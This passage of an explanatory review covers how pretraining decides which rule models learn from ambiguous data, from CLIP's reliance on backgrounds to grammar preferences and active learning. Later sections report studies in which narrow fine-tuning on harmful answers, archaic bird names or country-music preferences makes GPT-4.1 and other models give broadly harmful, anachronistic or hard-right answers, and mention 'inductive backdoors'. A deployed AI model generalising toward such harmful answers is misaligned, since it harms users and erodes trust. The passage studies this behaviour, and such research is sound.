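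Teterwak and colleagues concluded that current methods mostly exploit pretrained features instead of learning new ones that generalise. The zero-shot results suggest a less extreme conclusion. CLIPood improved on the zero-shot model by 9.0 points on images that pretraining had aligned poorly and by 5.7 points on those it had aligned well. Fine-tuning therefore taught the model something useful about the poorly aligned images, although they also left more room for improvement.

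The fine-tuning data underspecify the task because they contain little information about how to treat a new kind of image. A careful method could preserve the connection between such images and their labels if the model had already learned it in pretraining, but otherwise the methods had little other information to use.

### CLIP's own false cues

Pretraining can also connect a label with the wrong part of an image. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test called CounterAnimal to find such cases. They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a site for sharing wildlife observations, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They kept an animal if one CLIP model's accuracy differed by more than 5 points between the easiest and hardest backgrounds for that animal. The final set has 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 photographs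 on the easy backgrounds and 5,926 on the hard ones.

The model recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow but 70.91% on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.76% against the sky to 41.84% in trees. The table compares vision transformers of several sizes. LAION-2B is a larger version of LAION with two billion pairs, and DataComp is a more carefully filtered collection.

| Architecture | Training data | Easy backgrounds | Hard backgrounds | Drop |
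|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, used to choose the photographs | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's CLIP data | 69.1 | 45.6 | 23.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 79.8 | 64.4 | 15.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's CLIP data | 73.1 | 56.6 | 16.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 83.7 | 72.7 | 11.1 |
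| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 |

ImageNet models often lost less accuracy than CLIP models of the same size. Larger CLIP models lost less than smaller ones, and filtering the training data also reduced the drop. Adding more data from the same source made little difference. ViT-B/16 lost 20.9 points when trained on LAION-400M and 20.0 points when trained on LAION-2B.

Wang and colleagues also proved that the contrastive loss can favour the background. In their model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The image and its caption both contain an intended feature with mean $y$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a background feature with mean $\mu a$ and standard deviation $\sigma_b$. The background $a$, also $+1$ or $-1$, equals $y$ with a probability $p$ close to 1. If the background is prominent enough and less noisy than the intended feature, the error rate on images whose background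 disagrees with the label is at least about $1-\Phi(\kappa)$, where

$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma^2 + 2 - 2\mu p}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma^2)^2\sigma^2 + (2\mu p - 1)^2\sigma_b^2}}$$

and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. With $\sigma = 1$, $\sigma_b = 0.5$, $\mu = 2$ and $p$ very close to 1, $\kappa$ is $-0.4$, so the model gets at least about 66% of these images wrong. The matching bound for images whose background agrees with the label gives an accuracy of at least about 98%. This is much like the example of the red squares and blue circles, except that the ambiguity is now in the pretraining data.

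### How the choice of test affects the comparison

To find CLIP's weaknesses, Wang and colleagues used a CLIP model's errors to choose the photographs in CounterAnimal. The dataset therefore can't fairly show that CLIP is less robust than ImageNet models. The older test ImageNet-A has the opposite problem, because its creators used an ImageNet model's errors to choose the photographs.

The selection could also produce a gap by chance. The average group has about 150 photographs, so when accuracy is around 60%, the standard error of the difference between two groups is nearly 6 points, more than the 5-point threshold. A group could be classed as hard because its photographs happened to be blurry or awkwardly posed, which would make them difficult for other models too. Chance is unlikely to explain drops as large as the vultures', but it may explain some of the smaller ones.

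Testing on images that were not selected based on a model's errors avoids this problem. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compares 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 models without this kind of pretraining, using labels that describe what is unusual about each image in ImageNet's standard validation set. Relative to overall accuracy, CLIP models were more robust on six of ten factors, including texture, shape and small objects. They were less robust to unusual poses and partly visible objects, and about equally robust to backgrounds.

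Robustness also varied with the pretraining source. CLIP models trained on LAION handled unusual shapes better, while those trained on OpenAI's data handled unusual backgrounds and poses better. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion image-text pairs from LAION all followed the same trend. This is consistent with the source of the data, rather than its size, determining which kinds of variation a model handles better.

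### Checking whether backgrounds cause the errors

A lower score on grass doesn't prove that a model relied on snow. For more direct evidence, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, hid groups of similar image patches from CLIP and measured how much the image's match with the predicted label weakened. They counted an error as background-driven if the patches that mattered most lay mainly in the background.

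On CounterAnimal, the CLIP model studied misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Backgrounds drove 6.23% of the errors in the easy group and 7.26% in the hard group. By these figures, these errors account for only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap between the groups. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

However, this method may underestimate the effect of backgrounds. A model might rely mostly on the animal but assign two species almost equal probability, so that the background determines which one it predicts. If that prediction were wrong, Agarwal and colleagues would count the error as driven by the animal.

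Agarwal and colleagues then built a test called COVAR, which varies the background directly. They used an image editor to put the objects from 50 images in each of 33 ImageNet classes on 20 backgrounds, which gave 33,000 images. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.78 points on average, but it barely changed for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others. Some of the loss may come from flaws in the edited images. Backgrounds now caused 15.6% of errors. When they also made the objects smaller, that share roughly doubled for most of the 18 CLIP models they tested.

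Larger models made fewer errors overall but about as many background-driven ones. For three LAION-2B models of increasing size, background-driven errors affected 6.8%, 6.5% and 6.8% of all images (the error rate multiplied by the background-driven share). On CounterAnimal, the accuracy drop for the same models shrank from 16.0 to 10.6 points as size increased. Increasing model size may therefore mainly reduce other kinds of error.

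Models with the same training data and nearly equal accuracy can differ in how much they rely on backgrounds. Two smaller models trained on DataComp scored 55.8% and 55.7% on the images with new backgrounds, but backgrounds caused 23.6% of the errors for the model that divides images into large patches and 14.2% for the one that uses smaller patches.

The training procedure matters in other ways too. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues, 2022) found that CLIP is poor at locating objects and suggested that this makes it confuse them with their backgrounds. The researchers changed how the network combines information from different parts of an image and started it from other pretrained weights. Training on the same 12 million captioned images, they raised the overlap between the regions the model picked out and those marked by people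 from 17.5% to 50.8%. The new model was also more robust to changed backgrounds on Waterbirds.

### Text prompts and trained classifiers

How developers use CLIP affects which false cues matter. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) compared text prompts with linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image embeddings. They broke the embeddings into thousands of simpler components and found over 220 failure cases by looking for components that contributed far more than usual when CLIP confidently mislabeled an image. They then tested how well the prompts and the classifiers could each separate real members of a class from these misleading images.

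Text prompts were less affected by spurious visual cues than the linear classifiers, and larger CLIP models did better than smaller ones. But prompts did much worse with writing inside images and with ambiguous words, such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. More detailed prompts helped, especially with writing. The comparison on spurious cues may favour prompts, because the misleading images included 50 known ImageNet artefacts, which a classifier trained on ImageNet is likely to have learned.

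Dreyer and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma from the embeddings of a CLIP model made for skin images. The classifier used a red tint as evidence that a lesion was harmless. When they added red to the images, its accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%. After they retrained the classifier with random changes to the component for redness, adding red lowered accuracy by 5.1 points instead of 20.6. The pretrained model's embeddings encoded redness, but the classifier learned to rely on it from the task data.

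### What an audit can establish

Retraining without part of the data gives the clearest evidence on whether pretraining removes ambiguity or moves it. CLIP's ability to recognise drawings depended heavily on drawings in its pretraining data. For drawings, then, pretraining moved much of the ambiguity that ImageNet left into the choice of pretraining data. To show that pretraining had removed the ambiguity, researchers would need models that follow the intended rule under conditions that an audit has confirmed were absent from pretraining. CLIP still recognised some sketches after similar images were removed, but this is only weak evidence of that, because it had seen other sketches.

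The evidence about false cues is less direct because it comes from the errors of trained models. To show that snowy photographs cause CLIP's errors with polar bears on grass, researchers would have to change how often polar bears appear with snow in the pretraining data and then retrain the model. They can do this with LAION, which is public, but not with the data for the original CLIP, which OpenAI has not released.

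## Training on data that fit more than one rule

Researchers can also make a task ambiguous on purpose and see which rule a pretrained model follows. They take two rules, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and build training examples on which both give the right label, as in the example of the red squares and blue circles. Then they test the model $f$ on a set $T$ of inputs where the rules disagree, and count how often it follows each one:

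$$\text{accuracy on } h = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=h(x)]$$

With only two labels, the accuracies on $h_1$ and $h_2$ add up to 1, and a value near 0.5 means no clear preference for either rule. A consistent preference could come from pretraining, later training or a general tendency of networks to learn simple rules.

### Learning to prefer grammar

*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) provides some of the best evidence in pretraining's favour. It pairs four grammatical features with five surface features to make 20 ambiguous tasks. In one task, every sentence labelled 1 has its main verb in the "-ing" form and contains the word "the", while sentences labelled 0 have neither. "The dog that barked was sleeping" would get a 1 and "A dog that was barking slept" a 0. The model's answer to "A dog that barked was sleeping" shows which rule it learned.

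Warstadt and colleagues pretrained twelve RoBERTa models, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They compared these with the public RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words. They also fine-tuned each model on unambiguous versions of the tasks and left out the results for any feature that a model could not learn. In some runs, they replaced a small share of the ambiguous examples with counterexamples that fit only the grammatical rule.

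| Pretraining text | Preference with no counterexamples | Share of counterexamples at which the grammatical rule began to win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | surface | more than 1% |
| 10 million | surface | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | surface | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | surface | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion (RoBERTa-base) | grammar overall, but often surface | often none |

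Most of the models, including many with little pretraining, could learn the grammatical features from unambiguous data, but they still followed the surface rule when the data fit both rules. Models therefore needed far less pretraining text to be able to use a grammatical feature than to prefer it. The results also extend Tu and colleagues' finding on HANS that pretrained models learned from rare counterexamples. Models with more pretraining needed fewer counterexamples, and RoBERTa-base sometimes needed none.

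The preference depended on the competing cue. RoBERTa-base usually ignored the presence of "the", but all the models relied heavily on capitalisation, and most ignored sentence length even when the training data contained no counterexamples. Only one checkpoint was trained on the largest amount of text, and it came from another team. Its data included news and web pages that the smaller collections lacked, so some of its advantage may come from the kind of text rather than the amount.

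### Asking for the labels that settle the matter

A pretrained model can be useful on an ambiguous task without preferring the right rule, provided it is uncertain about the inputs where the rules disagree. Tamkin and colleagues tested this with active learning, in which a model trained on a few labelled examples selects further examples for a person to label. They chose the examples with the highest value of

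$$a(x) = -\max_y\, p(y\mid x)$$

which are the ones where the model's most likely answer has the lowest probability. They then retrained the model with the new labels and repeated the process. The table compares this method with labelling random examples.

| Dataset | Gain in accuracy | Reduction in labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 11 points | 5 times fewer |
| iWildCam, animals photographed at new locations | 9 points | 1.8 times fewer |
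| Treeperson, photographs where people usually appear with buildings | 2 points | 1.6 times fewer |
| Amazon reviews by new reviewers | 1 point | 1.3 times fewer |

On Waterbirds, active learning with the pretrained model selected far more mismatched pictures, such as landbirds on water, than random sampling would have. Accuracy on those pictures rose by 25 points on average. Networks of the same design without pretraining gained nothing from active learning or did worse. A network pretrained on a smaller version of ImageNet also gained nothing on iWildCam, so the amount or variety of pretraining data probably matters.

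The labels resolved the ambiguity, though pretraining reduced the number needed. The method also requires a pool that contains some counterexamples and a model whose predictions on them are uncertain. If a model relied heavily on the background, it would classify a landbird on water as a waterbird with high confidence, and the method would be less likely to request a label for that picture.

### Strong preferences are hard to override

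Some pretrained models strongly prefer one rule over another when the data fit both. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) prompted two versions of GPT-3 with 16 labelled examples that fitted two rules. In one prompt, the examples were positive film reviews and negative restaurant reviews, so the label could stand for either sentiment or subject. Both versions usually chose sentiment, and they also preferred it over cues such as length and punctuation. On tasks with pairs of sentences, the original GPT-3 tended to follow shallow cues such as word overlap, while the version trained to follow instructions chose the intended meaning. That version also had different pretraining data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of instruction training.

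Si and colleagues then tried to make the models use the less natural rule. Without help, the instruction-trained version followed it on 30.5% of test inputs. Stating the rule in the prompt raised this to 54.7%, and including examples that contradicted the other rule raised it to 51.6%. Explaining each label worked best, at 64.3%. Newer models follow instructions much better, but a user still has to know that a task is ambiguous to write an instruction that clarifies it.

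### When every sample agrees

Some programming tools try to detect ambiguity by sampling several programs from a model, running them on the same inputs, and asking the user a question if the results differ. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* shows why this often fails. One task in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, asks for the largest value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. For a list containing 3, 4.5 and "pear", the answer could be 4.5, or 3 if only whole numbers count. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that allowed decimals, but the benchmark's tests required the largest whole number.

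The study sampled 25 programs per task from each of three models, using MBPP descriptions that had been made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. All 25 programs behaved alike on 23.8% to 61.6% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw. With ten programs per task, all ten behaved alike and were wrong on 23% to 55% of the tasks, compared with roughly 10% to 16% for the original descriptions.

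A larger sample would reveal some of the missing interpretations. If $k$ programs all agree, we can be 95% confident that the chance of the next one differing is at most $\epsilon$, where

$$k = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\epsilon)}$$

If 10 sampled programs all match, a different interpretation could still appear up to 26% of the time. With 25 matching programs, the limit is 11%, and getting it below 1% would take about 300 programs per task. But no sample size can reveal an interpretation that the model never produces. Sampling measures how often the model produces each interpretation, and a description can allow several even if training has led the model to produce only one.

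Clarifying questions only partly made up for the ambiguous descriptions. GPT-4.1-mini solved 36.4% of the ambiguous tasks at first and 51.3% after it could question a simulated user, compared with 75.8% when it had the original descriptions. The questions were based on differences between the sampled programs, so when every program shared a wrong assumption, the questions might cover only minor details. The share of tasks on which the programs agreed on a wrong answer rose from 23.0% to 48.7%. Some rise was inevitable because the conversation stopped once the programs agreed, but it meant that this method could no longer detect the remaining errors.

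### Old names for birds

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject creates a similar ambiguity, because the data fit both a rule about that subject and a rule about the model's behaviour in general. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 requests for a bird species, each answered with a name used in the 19th century but not today. The model then behaved as if it were in the 19th century on other subjects too. It gave the number of US states as 38 and described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

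Their explanation uses Bayes' rule. Let $D$ be the fine-tuning data, $H_{19}$ the rule "answer as if it were the 19th century", and $H_{\text{bird}}$ the rule "do so only when asked about birds". Both rules make the data equally likely, and far more likely than the model's usual modern behaviour would. So

$$\frac{P(H_{19}\mid D)}{P(H_{\text{bird}}\mid D)} = \frac{P(D\mid H_{19})}{P(D\mid H_{\text{bird}})}\cdot\frac{P(H_{19})}{P(H_{\text{bird}})} = \frac{P(H_{19})}{P(H_{\text{bird}})}$$

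The data rule out modern behaviour but fit both of the other rules, so which one the model learns depends on the prior. Betley and colleagues suggest that the prior favours $H_{19}$ because pretraining text includes many speakers from the 19th century and none who talk like one only when naming birds. The bird-only rule may also be more complex for the network to represent. They offer this explanation after the fact and don't claim that they could have used it to predict the result.

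### Emergent misalignment

The best-studied case of this kind is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on harmful answers in one area, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Experts in a pre-registered survey did not predict it. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner et al., 2026) investigates why models learn the general behaviour when the data require only the narrow one.

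Soligo and colleagues first built datasets that produced general misalignment more consistently, and with more coherent answers, than earlier ones. Models fine-tuned on different datasets developed nearly the same direction for general misalignment in their internal activity, and changing the activity along that direction changed how harmful the answers were. The models could also learn to give bad answers only on the harmful subject when the researchers added a penalty on the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model's predictions and the original model's, which discouraged changes on other subjects.

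The general solution was better on every measure. It reached a lower training loss and was more efficient, requiring a smaller change to the model. It was also more stable, since disturbing the learned weights raised the loss less. The general direction had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text, which suggests that pretraining had already made it important.

The difference in loss means that the two solutions did not fit the training data equally well, which complicates the comparison with the coloured shapes. One possible reason for the difference is that a model with the narrow rule has to classify each question as inside or outside the harmful subject. If it assigns only a 95% probability to the question being inside, and would give a good answer otherwise, it gives the bad answer a probability of at most about 0.95. This adds about 0.05 to the training loss, which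 a model that gives bad answers everywhere avoids. Part of the preference for the general rule may therefore come from the training objective.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes the idea of a single misalignment direction. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1, the directions for bad medical and financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). The model fine-tuned on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.30%, while removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. The format of the data may explain the conflict. The medical and financial datasets both consist of people asking for advice, and when Li and colleagues rewrote the same content in another format, such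 as medical advice as code, misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average.

### What the model's activity predicts beforehand

If pretraining affects how a model generalizes from narrow fine-tuning data, we should be able to predict some of that generalization before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues took 822 questions that people had asked chatbots and measured how close each was to the harmful training data in the original model's internal activity. Questions closer to that data got more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset.

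That correlation overstates how well the method predicts any single answer. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 questions at a time, which removes much of the noise, and reported the result from each network's best layer. For three of the four datasets, the closer questions were also more open-ended, so they left more room for a harmful answer. The fourth, insecure code, showed no such pattern, so open-endedness can't be the whole explanation.

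*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports that a model's activity before narrow fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variance in individual questions' later scores. This held for both the purely pretrained model and the version trained to follow instructions, so some of the relevant structure was present before instruction training. But different narrow datasets gave the same model different patterns of harm across questions, so the starting point does not fully determine the outcome.

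Mehri and Schütze found a link in the same direction for harmless knowledge, and it held when they changed the set of labels, the random pairing of answers with labels, and the fine-tuning seed.

Superficial features of the data also matter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but this effect depended largely on a difference in answer length. Once the lengths matched, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. Some apparent evidence about deep preferences from pretraining may therefore reflect accidental patterns in the fine-tuning data.

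### Changing what comes before fine-tuning

Predicting the outcome from a finished model doesn't show that pretraining caused it. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) changed the pretraining data directly, using a small GPT-2 model and an artificial language. Each task had two acceptable answers, such as the last item in a sequence (answer A) or the first (answer B). They pretrained the model on a mixture of both, trained it to give answer A everywhere, and then fine-tuned it to give answer B for one task in one subject area. They then measured how much answer B spread to other areas.

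| Share of the second answer in pretraining | Spread on the easiest task | Spread on the hardest task |
|---|---|---|
| 32.5% | between 15% and 18% | about 7% |
| 100% | between 15% and 18% | about 15% |

The pretraining mixture had little effect on the easiest task but roughly doubled the spread on the hardest one. The spread also rose as a share of the effect in the original area, from 20% to 37%, so the increase was not just because fine-tuning had worked better there.

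In a separate experiment with six tasks, answers spread further on tasks that the model had learned well. Askin and colleagues suggest that a well-learned task uses the same computation in every subject area, so changing it in one area changes it in the others. If so, pretraining could matter on easy tasks too, even when the mixture of answers makes little difference, by determining whether the model forms a shared computation. The second answer was never rare in pretraining, so the experiment can't show what happens when a model has hardly seen the behaviour.

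The order of the pretraining data can also matter. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, trained two-layer Transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on the examples in the prompt. Some models were trained on equal amounts of both tasks throughout. Others began with 90% of the data from one task and moved gradually to an equal mixture. All 100 models with the changing mixture learned to generalise, compared with 22 of the 100 with the constant one.

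Bruijns and colleagues then fine-tuned the successful models to refuse one task, using data in which 10% of the examples showed them still performing the other. Models from the constant mixture often refused both tasks early in fine-tuning, but those from the changing mixture rarely did. The difference appears to come from how the networks had organised the tasks. When the researchers disabled the attention component in the second layer, models from the constant mixture got much worse at both tasks, while models from the changing mixture dropped to 2.06% accuracy on one task and kept 99.1% on the other. The changing mixture included more examples of one task overall, but the results were equivalent when the researchers swapped which task came first.

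### Pretrained preferences and simplicity

Neural networks tend to learn simple rules even without pretraining, as Scimeca and colleagues found when theirs sorted objects by colour. The results on ambiguous data might therefore have little to do with what a model learned in pretraining. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to compare the two explanations. They treat learning as a search for the rule $p$ that minimises

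$$L(p) + N\,D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per example that the rule's prediction errors cost. A learner switches from a shortcut to a more accurate but more complex rule when

$$N > \frac{L(p_{\text{complex}})-L(p_{\text{shortcut}})}{D(p_{\text{shortcut}})-D(p_{\text{complex}})}$$

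If the complex rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the simple one and saves 0.1 bits per example, the learner switches to it at 10,000 examples. When the data are fully ambiguous, both rules predict the labels equally well, so the complex rule saves nothing and the learner keeps the simple one, however much of the same data it sees. Experiments with coloured handwritten digits broadly matched the theory's predictions.

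Marty and colleagues point out that the length of a rule's description depends on the learner, because existing knowledge can make the rule shorter to describe. "Speak like someone from the 19th century" would take a great many bits to explain to an untrained network, but perhaps very few to explain to a model trained on thousands of 19th-century books. Pretraining and simplicity are therefore competing explanations only if simplicity has a fixed meaning, such as how easily a network learns a rule from a random start.

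A fixed notion of simplicity can't easily explain the results of Warstadt and colleagues. Checking for the word "the" is simpler than finding the main verb, and every model had the same fine-tuning data, but models with more pretraining leaned more towards the grammatical rule. Their counterexample results also fit the formula, if more pretraining lowers the extra complexity of the grammatical rule. The copying experiment is even harder to explain this way, since the networks had the same design and differed only in their mixture of tasks over time.

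Cultural associations provide further evidence that pretraining influences which rule a model learns. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 100 questions about music, with answers that favoured country music and never mentioned politics. On a test designed to draw out hard-right views, the model's average extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. Simplicity doesn't explain why training on a preference for country music would lead to right-wing answers, so the model had probably learned the association from human writing. In their broader tests, putting five training examples in the prompt moved the original model's answers in the same direction as fine-tuning, though less far, so the association must already have been in its weights.

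Some of these shifts may not reflect a coherent ideology. Fine-tuning on right-leaning economics also raised the score on a test for hard-left views, from 0.11 to 0.31, so the model may have become more willing to go along with leading questions of either political leaning. Prompting also doesn't always predict the effects of fine-tuning. When Li and colleagues put eight examples of harmful answers in a prompt, the harm did not follow the pattern they had found after fine-tuning, and was on average greater for questions further from the fine-tuning data.

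Askin and colleagues' synthetic language provides the best evidence that a narrow lesson can spread without cultural associations. Neither kind of answer in that language had any moral meaning, but a change in one subject area still spread to others. A tendency to reuse shared computations may be enough to cause this, while pretraining determines which computations the model shares and which behaviours it groups together.

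The bird-name result could provide a more direct test. Researchers could pretrain two models on the same text, but add text from many modern speakers who use 19th-century names only for birds to one model's data, then fine-tune both on the same 208 examples. If Betley and colleagues are right about the prior, the model pretrained with the added text should be less likely to say that the United States has 38 states.
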